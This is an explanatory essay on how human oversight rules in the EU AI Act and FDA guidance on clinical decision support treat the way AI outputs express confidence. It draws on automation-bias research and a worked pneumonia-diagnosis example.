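# Human oversight rules and the way AI outputs express confidence

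## What do human oversight rules try to secure, and why might an AI's wording matter?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop an AI system in use. For example, a radiologist looks at a scan that software has flagged, or a loan officer reviews a credit score before turning an applicant down. Lawmakers and regulators rely heavily on such arrangements. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires them for "high-risk" systems, which face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical software and the guidance on models that banks follow also depend on a professional's judgement. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in American public-sector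 policy. The reasoning is that accountability stays intact if the system assists and a person checks.

The reviewer, the person who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect, often knows the system only through what appears on the screen. An output's interaction style consists of features such as how certain it sounds, whether it includes a number, how long it is, where it puts the main point, and how readily it agrees with what the user already thinks. Its expressed confidence is the degree of certainty it conveys, in words or numbers. A rule can require a reviewer but leave all these features to the software's designers. Whether that leaves a gap in oversight depends on what the reviewer is there to do.

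### Why put a person there at all

Policymakers rarely say what they want human oversight to achieve. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine distinct reasons why a law might place a person in an automated decision. The plainest is to catch errors, which the paper illustrates with a case from Michigan. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that, with no human involved, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began to take money from wages and tax refunds when no answer came. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, 44% were wrong. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The figures suggest that review helps, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error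 rate after human review is still high.

Another reason for human oversight is that a person can judge the individual case. Software may correctly estimate a treatment's risk for patients in general, assuming that a blood transfusion will be available if something goes wrong. That assumption fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. The physician knows about the refusal and is there to supply this information, which the program lacks.

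Oversight rules also try to ensure that someone answers for the decision. Crootof and her co-authors accept that this can be fair when the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final call. Without those, the reviewer becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person blamed for an outcome they could not affect. Elish's related term, the "moral crumple zone", describes a person who takes the blame so that the technology and its makers do not. Holding people accountable also does not reliably make them check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference to pilots' performance in simulated flights, but pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors.

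An AI's wording matters more for some of the nine reasons than for others. Some laws may require a human merely to slow a process down, save a job, or show that something has been done. Wording doesn't matter for these purposes, because the person only has to be present. It does matter for catching errors, because the reviewer has to recognise which recommendations need a second look. It also matters for responsibility. If a system's own estimate is very uncertain and its output hides this, the reviewer lacks some of the information that would make it fair to blame them.

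Human oversight works only if people can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green objects that oversight policies assume this ability without examining it. Sterz and colleagues report in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that operators have caught automated errors in some settings, but that the assumptions behind oversight have also drawn substantial criticism.

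### Automation bias

Much of the doubt goes back to aviation. As computers took over navigation, fuel planning and fault detection in the cockpit, psychologists began to study how this affected the crew's watchfulness. They used the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is following an automated directive without verifying it, or despite other evidence against it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

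Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the key experiment in 1999, in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator. Each student kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, which took constant attention. They also watched a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half the students had only these instruments, while the rest also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. According to Aviation Today (2000), the researchers told the students with the aid beforehand that it was highly reliable but not infallible, and that the instruments were always right.

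Across 100 events, the aid did not flag six that required action and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid could have caught the wrong directives by checking an instrument they knew to be accurate, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six (about 65%), and only one student followed none.

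The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The experiment therefore gives no reason to switch such aids off, but it shows that having one worsens performance on the events where a human check was supposed to help.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Evidently, they could be sceptical of the aid in general and still obey a particular wrong directive. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds, which fits Skitka's comparison with "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort when others share a task.

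Professional pilots behaved much like the students at a desktop simulator. In a simulated flight that Aviation Today describes, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them before take-off that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

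The 1999 experiment varied whether people had an aid, but not how the aid's directives were phrased. People still made errors despite a general warning in advance. The experiment could not show whether attaching a sign of doubt to the six wrong directives would have prevented some of those errors.

### Three things a rule can govern

Lawmakers can address automation bias by regulating three things. The first is the reviewer, including who checks the output and what training, time and authority to override it they have. The second is the information the reviewer receives, such as the system's known error rate, the data behind a recommendation, or the reasons for it. The third is how the particular output is expressed.

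The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes all three, though not under those names. The Supervisor oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, which can use the checklist to assess themselves. For the reviewer, it includes a maximum workload per shift and a task description that states the power to override. For information, it includes plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasons for each decision. It also has an item for showing outputs with confidence scores, which is at least partly a matter of expression.

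Information and expression can be only partly separated, because some features of an AI's output do both. A probability printed beside a diagnosis, for example, adds a fact and also changes how the diagnosis comes across. A workable test is to keep the system's estimate fixed, change only the presentation, and see what else changes. Some features are clearly expression. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that even the colours in which a display shows a decision can incline a reviewer to accept it hastily, though changing a colour adds no fact about the case.

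Theories of oversight have tended not to treat expression as a separate factor. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective only under four conditions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) restates: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, control over one's own conduct (not being tired or drunk, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. Expression has to be included under knowledge, along with what I have called information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to treating expression separately, since it lists "uncertainty communication" among the technical features that may be prerequisites for effective oversight.

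### A diagnosis at 70%

Suppose a hospital system analyses a patient's record and images and arrives at a 70% probability of pneumonia and a 20% probability of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Various other conditions share the remaining 10%. The system could present this result to the physician in any of these ways:

- "The patient has pneumonia."
- "The findings suggest pneumonia, although other causes are possible."
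- "Pneumonia, 70%. Next most likely: pulmonary embolism, 20%."

The physician learns from the flat assertion which diagnosis ranked first, but not by what margin. The system might print the same sentence at 99%, so it is hard to decide which cases to re-examine. If 100 patients have a leading diagnosis at 99% and another 100 have one at 70%, and these figures match how often the diagnoses prove right, about 31 of the 200 diagnoses will be wrong, 30 of them in the 70% group. A physician who has time to re-examine only 100 patients and can't tell the groups apart will reach, on average, 15 or 16 of the errors. If the system shows the percentages, a physician with the same skill, authority and workload can re-examine the 70% group and reach 30.

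The hedged sentence does better because it signals some doubt, but how much better depends on how the system usually uses such wording. One reader may take "suggest" to mean slightly better than even odds and another to mean near certainty, and neither can tell from the sentence which is right. The sentence also mentions only "other causes" without naming the clot. If the system attaches the same phrase to every diagnosis, the phrase carries no information about this patient, and a physician who takes it seriously could reject correct advice.

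The third version includes it, so the physician can consider the stakes as well as the odds. If a scan would settle whether there is a clot, the expected harm of skipping it is 0.2 times the harm of a missed clot. On this simple reckoning, the scan is worth ordering whenever the harm of a missed clot is more than five times the cost and risk of the scan, even though pneumonia is still much more likely. The physician couldn't do this calculation from either of the other sentences.

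A 70% confidence score does not show whether the system's 70% diagnoses prove right seven times in ten, a property known as calibration. The checklist's footnote defines a confidence score as an indication of "how confident the model is in its output", which is different from how often the model is right. The physician also cannot tell from the score whether it takes account of something the patient mentioned in the corridor. A precise-looking percentage may also lead the physician to defer to the system more than is justified.

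A rule that governs only the reviewer might require a qualified physician who is trained on the system and has enough time and full authority to overrule it. The hospital would comply equally well with any of the three presentations. A rule about information may not distinguish them either, because a manual stating that the system is right in 85% of cases overall could accompany any of the three and would give the physician no further information about this patient. To distinguish the presentations, a rule has to cover what each individual output conveys about its own uncertainty.

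### Why fluent text makes this harder

How a system expressed confidence was a fairly limited issue with older systems. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool that highlights suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. Its designers choose the format once, and a reviewer can learn over time what a given score tends to mean.

Large language models generate text, which has no such fixed place to state doubt. Prose expresses confidence through its verbs, qualifiers, order of points and omissions, and a model can write a guess as smoothly as a well-supported finding. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) contrast checking a single prediction or risk score with checking long-form text or code, which often has no single correct answer to compare it against. The reviewer must also catch hallucinations, which are fabricated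 or inaccurate statements presented as fact.

The problem gets worse as an output gets longer. If a patient summary makes ten statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If all ten are stated in the same confident tone, the reviewer has no cue about which to check first, and the summary as a whole seems more reliable than it is.

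## What does the EU AI Act require of the way a system presents its output?

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024 and modeled much of it on product-safety law. Most duties for high-risk systems therefore fall on the provider, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or employer, uses the system under its own authority and has separate duties. The Act places no duties on the reviewer, but it requires the provider and deployer to make the reviewer's oversight possible.

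A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may have a sensitive use listed in Annex III to the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. Or it may be, or be part of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do.

### When the duties begin

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards and official guidance were late, and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

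The pneumonia system from the previous section would probably be a medical device, so the later date would apply to it. Its provider may also have fewer duties, because the amended Act lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15, including the article on oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the provider may keep selling new units of the same model. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A hiring tool launched in mid-2027 for private employers could therefore be used for years without having to comply with Article 14. The Regulation does not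 specify whether switching the tool to a newer language model that phrases every assessment more confidently would be a significant design change.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". That phrase is the article's closest reference to how output is presented. It does not specify which tools, so they could be a stop button, a dashboard of past errors or a confidence score beside each result. Because effective oversight is a design requirement, a provider cannot leave it entirely for a hospital to arrange after purchase.

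Under paragraph 2, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from intended use or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Paragraph 4 names automation bias, so a provider would struggle to argue that it did not foresee reviewers accepting wrong outputs too readily.

Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If a provider relies mainly on measures for the deployer, those measures will mostly concern the reviewer, and the way the system words its output can easily be overlooked. A hospital, for example, can change its shifts and train its physicians, but it usually can't rewrite the sentences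 that a vendor's software prints.

Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that reviewers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
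- (c) interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Point (c) concerns the output itself, while points (d) and (e) concern the reviewer's power and point (a) concerns knowledge of the system in general. If a system displays "The patient has pneumonia" when its estimate is 70%, a physician who assumes that the estimate is close to 100% has not interpreted the output correctly. She was not careless, because nothing on the screen could have corrected her.

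Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have each verified it separately. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are some of the main uses of the technology, but the rule does not apply to them where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

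Even where the rule applies, how much the second person adds depends on what both people see. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 16% of false matches, but if the same emphatic message misleads them in the same cases, both will confirm 40%, the same share as one officer working alone. Paragraph 5 requires separate verification but has no rule about what the system displays to the two officers.

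### Instructions, accuracy figures and the deployer's part

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must design high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A provider whose system gives only a verdict might find this requirement hard to meet. The article covers the deployer's understanding but not the reviewer's, so a hospital's technical staff may know what a result means while the physician on the night shift does not.

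The rest of Article 13 covers the instructions for use, which must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures, including any technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in these instructions.

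As the pneumonia example showed, an overall accuracy figure does not help a reviewer decide which patients to re-examine. However, Article 15 instructs the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". These could include calibration, although the article does not mention it.

The deployer's central duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also use the system according to its instructions, monitor its operation, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. They remain free to organise their own staff and resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

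Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, so it can indirectly govern how a system's confidence is displayed. If the instructions require a hospital to leave the confidence display switched on, the hospital breaks Article 26 by hiding it to save screen space. If the instructions don't mention the display, nothing in the article prevents the hospital from hiding it.

The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. For high-risk systems, the requirement that reviewers be competent therefore comes mainly from Article 26.

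| Duty | Who must act | What it mainly governs |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1): design for effective oversight, with interface tools | Provider | Information, and arguably expression |
| 14(3): measures built in or left to the deployer | Provider | Whichever the provider chooses |
| 14(4)(a): understanding capacities and limits | Provider | Information |
| 14(4)(b): remaining aware of automation bias | Provider | Reviewer; expression only on a wide reading |
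| 14(4)(c): interpreting the output correctly | Provider | Information and expression |
| 14(4)(d) and (e): overriding and stopping | Provider | Reviewer |
| 14(5): verification by two people | Provider and deployer | Reviewer |
| 13(1): output that deployers can interpret | Provider | Information and expression |
| 13(2) and (3): instructions for use | Provider | Information |
| 15(3): declared accuracy | Provider | Information |
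| 26(1): following the instructions | Deployer | Whatever the instructions cover |
| 26(2): competence, training, authority, support | Deployer | Reviewer |

No row in the table lists "expression" alone. The Act addresses how an output sounds only through a broader duty about interpretation or effective oversight.

### What does it take to "remain aware"?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one the Act names. The Act requires providers to enable people to remain aware of this bias but does not explain how, and at least three readings are possible.

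**A warning is enough.** On this reading, the provider complies by telling reviewers that automation bias exists and what causes it. The wording gives this some support, because the duty concerns awareness of a "possible tendency", not reducing it, and the provider need only do what is appropriate and proportionate. This reading is also the easiest to comply with, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will adopt it.

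A warning in a manual may make a physician aware of the problem on the day of her training, but the Act's wording is "remain" aware, and it is hard to see how the manual keeps her aware at the three-hundredth scan. Paragraph 1 also requires effective oversight, and awareness may not be enough for that. In the 1999 flight-simulator experiment, the students knew that their aid could err and still followed most of its wrong directives. A provider who relies on a warning alone therefore risks falling short of the requirements, though whether better forms of warning help is an empirical question with its own literature.

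On one reading of Article 14, the interface must help the reviewer resist over-relying on the system's output. This reading combines paragraph 4 with paragraph 1, which mentions interface tools, and paragraph 3, which provides for measures built into the system. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading by describing mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer about whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals do not create duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

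The drafting history is less clear. Laux and Ruschemeier recount that the Commission's draft of April 2021 already referred to automation bias. An opinion of the European Parliament went further, citing experiments and calling for safety by design, together with trained human oversight, "in order to overcome such automation bias". That is a stronger goal than awareness of the bias, but the recitals of the final Act do not repeat the Parliament's explanation. A provider could therefore argue that the legislators considered the stronger goal and settled for awareness.

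Laux and Ruschemeier favour a demanding interpretation of Article 14, in which it calls for effective measures that make automation bias less likely. They draw examples from efforts to reduce implicit bias in American courts, such as prompts built into the working screen, slower decisions, and records that could reveal a pattern of bias over time. Yet they complain that the Act limits the provider's task to raising awareness, when some measures that reduce bias, such as a lighter workload, do not raise awareness. They conclude that if awareness turns out not to be enough, the requirement that oversight be effective obliges providers to do more.

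**No clause of the EU AI Act says that an output's wording must not induce automation bias.** Article 14(4)(b) is an awkward basis for such a rule, since a duty to keep someone alert to the bias is different from a duty not to cause it. The best scholarly support comes from Laux and Ruschemeier, who count among the factors behind automation bias the information the user receives, the design of the interface, and how the interface presents that information. They note that providers control these factors and suggest that Article 14(4)(b) is arguably aimed at them.

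This reading has a stronger argument behind it than the text of 14(4)(b) alone. A screen might show the reminder "AI can make mistakes" in the corner and the sentence "The patient has pneumonia" in the middle, when the system's own estimate is 70%. The reminder is the same for every patient, and the sentence leaves out the estimate, the one fact that would give the physician reason to look again at this patient. An authority that accepts the interface reading must ask whether the interface as a whole permits effective oversight. The wording of the output is part of the interface, so the authority can't sensibly assess the reminder and ignore the sentence.

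A provider could fairly object that Article 14 sets no standard for how confident an output may sound. Breaches of the article can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and a company facing such fines should be able to tell in advance what the law forbids. The provider could also point out that Article 14(4)(c) refers to "interpretation tools and methods", which suggests that it may explain a bare verdict on a separate screen and leave the verdict itself unchanged.

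Of the three readings, the interface reading fits the text best. The wording reading is plausible in the extreme case where an output hides uncertainty that the system has already estimated, but Article 14(4)(c) and Article 13(1), which concern correct interpretation, support it better than the clause about automation bias does. No regulator or court has had to choose among the readings, because the duties do not yet apply.

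### Who causes the bias, and who could prove it?

Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the Act places the duty to address automation bias on providers but not deployers. Article 14(4)(b) binds only the provider, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Yet the bias depends on the interface, tiredness, workload, training, the difficulty of the task, the social environment and whether the reviewer has to answer for the result. The deployer controls most of these factors, and its staff are the ones who accept wrong outputs. In their view, the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes.

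The criticism about context is largely right, though the Act partly addresses it. Under Article 14(3), a provider can identify measures for the deployer to implement, such as a limit on cases per hour. Article 13 requires the provider to describe its oversight measures in the instructions, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow them, so the instructions can take context into account. But this works only if the provider anticipates conditions in workplaces it may never have seen, and it has a commercial reason not to burden its customers. Laux and Ruschemeier also propose reading the deployer's duty to supply competent and trained reviewers in light of Article 14, so that deployers too must enable awareness as far as they control the causes. They call this reading possible and plausible, not settled.

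Article 14(1) imposes a design duty and mentions interface tools, but the Act has no rule that treats a design likely to induce overreliance as a fault in itself. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the Act does not even count a design prone to automation bias as a reason for classifying a system as high-risk.

Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that awareness of automation bias would be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and although courts do establish states of mind such as criminal intent, a single decision will rarely prove that automation bias was at work. A physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have checked it carefully and agreed with it. Psychologists detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptured knee ligaments on MRI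 scans; it attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance to automation bias. A regulator investigating one hospital's mistake has no such comparison, and Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-creating the conditions afterwards would probably cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers learned about the bias or check the time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions.

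Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the provider's own standard. The employer's reviewer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on such ratios than on context. If the reviewer approves the list, it is unclear whether that is automation bias or a legitimate judgement.

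Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, says the regulator can observe procedure, such as who was assigned to oversee the system and what training they received, but that this is a poor measure of whether they can really overrule it.

This difficulty gives some support to the wording reading, because an authority can read a system's outputs but can't observe a reviewer's awareness. Article 26 requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. If those logs record what the system displayed, an inspector could compare how certain the displayed statements were with how often they proved right. The comparison would show whether the provider had given reviewers a fair chance to avoid bias, though not whether any particular reviewer was biased.

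Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider worried about Article 14(4)(b) also has an incentive to encourage excessive correction, for example by having the system notify the reviewer of doubts about its results. A provider that attaches the same doubt to every result would easily protect itself, but the deployer and the patients or applicants concerned would suffer when staff reject correct recommendations. The article mentions overreliance but not underreliance. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest this may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as machines do not take over the decision.

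The duty does not apply to every system in an Annex III area. Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a system out of the high-risk class by making its own assessment that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily on supporting systems as well, and that Article 14 no longer applies to a system once the provider has reclassified it. Draft Commission guidelines on classification, open for consultation until June 2026, narrow this gap a little. According to Bauer, under the draft, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

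The General Data Protection Regulation applies a different test. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA judgment, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even though a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a provider and deployer could satisfy the AI Act's oversight duties and still produce what counts as an automated decision under Article 22. This seems to mean that presentation could matter legally here too, because a score presented emphatically is more likely to settle the outcome.

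### What official guidance and standards add

The detail that Article 14 lacks could come from three places: national guidance, Commission guidelines and European technical standards.

The fullest official guide to the article comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), and was written as part of a pilot scheme with companies. It is not binding, and the version of 10 December 2025 predates the amendments to the Act. To counter automation bias, the guide recommends training, with an assessment to confirm that people have absorbed it, and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether its staff notice. In the guide's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the physician has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. AESIA restricts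 the mode to test environments because planted errors could cause harm in real use.

Forced errors do much more than a warning because they measure what reviewers do rather than what they have read. They could also be used to test how the way an output expresses confidence affects reviewers, though the guide does not propose this. A deployer could plant the same wrong dose twice, once as a flat instruction and once with a stated probability, and compare how many physicians catch it each time.

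The guide does not cover confidence scores or how certain an output should sound. To help people interpret outputs correctly, it recommends moving from general information to details, adapting the language to the reader, and giving counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the result. In an example that comes close to a rule on tone, the insulin system should explain doses to patients in natural language, as their doctor would at a check-up. This would make the explanation easier to follow, but it would also make the software sound like a doctor, and the guide adds no condition that the explanation should convey any uncertainty in the output. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist does mention confidence scores, but it does not interpret Article 14.

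The Commission has not yet settled how providers should apply Article 14. The amended Article 96 requires it to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, so these should cover the duties of both providers and deployers. The European Parliament and Council set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with existing product law, but set no deadline for the guidelines on oversight. They said that supporting measures should be ready in good time before the high-risk duties begin.

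Standards may matter more than guidelines because, as the European Commission explains, a provider that follows the harmonised standards will benefit from a presumption that its system conforms to the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards in May 2023 and amended its request in June 2025. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA described it as still under development in December 2025, and the late arrival of standards was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties the following July.

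If the finished standard doesn't address expressed confidence, the presumption would make it hard for an authority to fault a provider's wording. A few technical clauses on the subject could have more practical effect than any argument about the word "remain". Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty would develop as the evidence does.

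### Other routes to tone

Article 5 bans certain practices for all AI systems, high-risk or not. Its ban on manipulation, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make one they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

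An overconfident diagnosis could meet much of this test. The physician decides without a fact she needed, she might have ordered a scan had she known it, and the patient may suffer serious harm. The Act does not require the provider to have intended the distortion, since the effect is enough. But the system must still use a manipulative or deceptive technique, and sounding too sure because of how its developers trained it is not obviously one, so Article 5 probably does not cover ordinary overconfidence. It does cover deliberate abuse, and a vendor that removed the percentages because it found that flat assertions raised acceptance rates would be at much greater risk of violating it.

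Article 50 requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, and providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. According to the European Commission, which has adopted guidelines on the article, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The Commission says this disclosure will help people to "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". Article 14(4)(b) has a similar aim, but the label under Article 50 is the same whether the answer is certain or a guess.

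Article 50 also requires a deployer that publishes AI-written text on a matter of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An editor who approves a fluent draft without checking it carefully therefore removes the label that would have made readers more cautious.

The last relevant duties are those on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under Article 53, these providers must document the model and give information to those companies. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies these duties includes harmful manipulation among those risks, but it covers large-scale or high-stakes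 distortion of beliefs and behaviour, not a hiring assistant that overstates a candidate's merits.

Article 53 could still affect how a product words its output, because the product's tone often comes from another company's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank on a recruitment system that uses such models to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The system's supplier is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. Punzi and colleagues argue that the employer then lacks this information too, and may struggle to maintain meaningful oversight. The supplier can at least test how the model phrases its assessments of sample candidates. If an update makes the model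 sound more certain, the supplier will have to repeat those tests, but it can do so only if it knows that the model has changed.

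## What does the FDA expect of software that advises clinicians?

In the United States, clinical software is exempt from regulation only if clinicians can check its reasoning and it meets certain other conditions. The AI Act, by contrast, regulates high-risk systems and requires them to allow for human oversight.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which normally include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), Congress narrowed the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 to exclude some clinical decision support (CDS), meaning software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about patients. Makers can sell excluded software without FDA clearance, and no FDA reviewer examines how its recommendations are worded.

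The FDA explains which software for clinicians it regards as a medical device in guidance that it last revised in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and "should" in it indicates only a recommendation. But the underlying statute is binding, so a company that ignores the guidance risks selling what the FDA regards as an unauthorised device.

### The four criteria

Software has to meet all four of the statute's criteria to fall outside the definition of a device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the current guidance, sets them out in the statute's language. In plainer terms, the maker must intend the software to:

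1. work without acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns or signals from sensors such as an electrocardiogram;
2. display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and practice guidelines;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
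4. enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The pneumonia system from the first section analyses images, so it fails the first criterion and is a device however it phrases its results. If the program instead read the radiologist's written report and the patient's symptoms and laboratory values, it would meet the first two criteria, and its status would depend on what it shows the physician and what she can check. If the vendor offered this version to patients, it would be a device, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

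The fourth criterion is the nearest American counterpart to Article 14. It is more direct than the European text in one respect, since it names the outcome Congress wanted to avoid, a clinician who relies primarily on the software. But it tests the maker's purpose, so a company can meet it by giving clinicians the means to review a recommendation, without showing that they use them. The FDA adds only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Yet the students in the 1999 flight-simulator experiment often didn't check their aid, even though they had the means to do so.

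### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, interpreted the third criterion strictly. Software failed if it gave a "specific" diagnostic or treatment output, including a risk score or probability for a specific disease, because it was then doing more than supporting the clinician. Software for time-critical decisions also failed. The FDA was strict partly because it thought automation bias was more likely when software gave a single answer than when it gave a list of options.

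This gave vendors that wanted to avoid FDA review a reason to delete percentages their systems had already calculated. Software that printed "Pneumonia, 70%. Next most likely: pulmonary embolism, 20%" was a device because it gave a probability for a specific disease. Software that printed only "Consider: pneumonia, pulmonary embolism" could qualify for the exclusion, but that list would look the same whether the estimates were 70% and 20% or 46% and 44%.

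The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 and dropped the statement about risk scores and probabilities. It also said that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion) where "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as a relaxed interpretation of the third criterion. Software covered by the policy is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse the policy without Congress.

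Several of the FDA's examples of software it does not intend to oversee produce numbers. One predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Another estimates the risk of death within 90 days and within a year of a lung transplant. But the FDA does intend to oversee the cardiovascular program as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or uses genetic data with no established relevance. Oversight now depends on how urgent the decision is and what data the number is based on, whereas in 2022 producing such a number was enough to make software subject to oversight.

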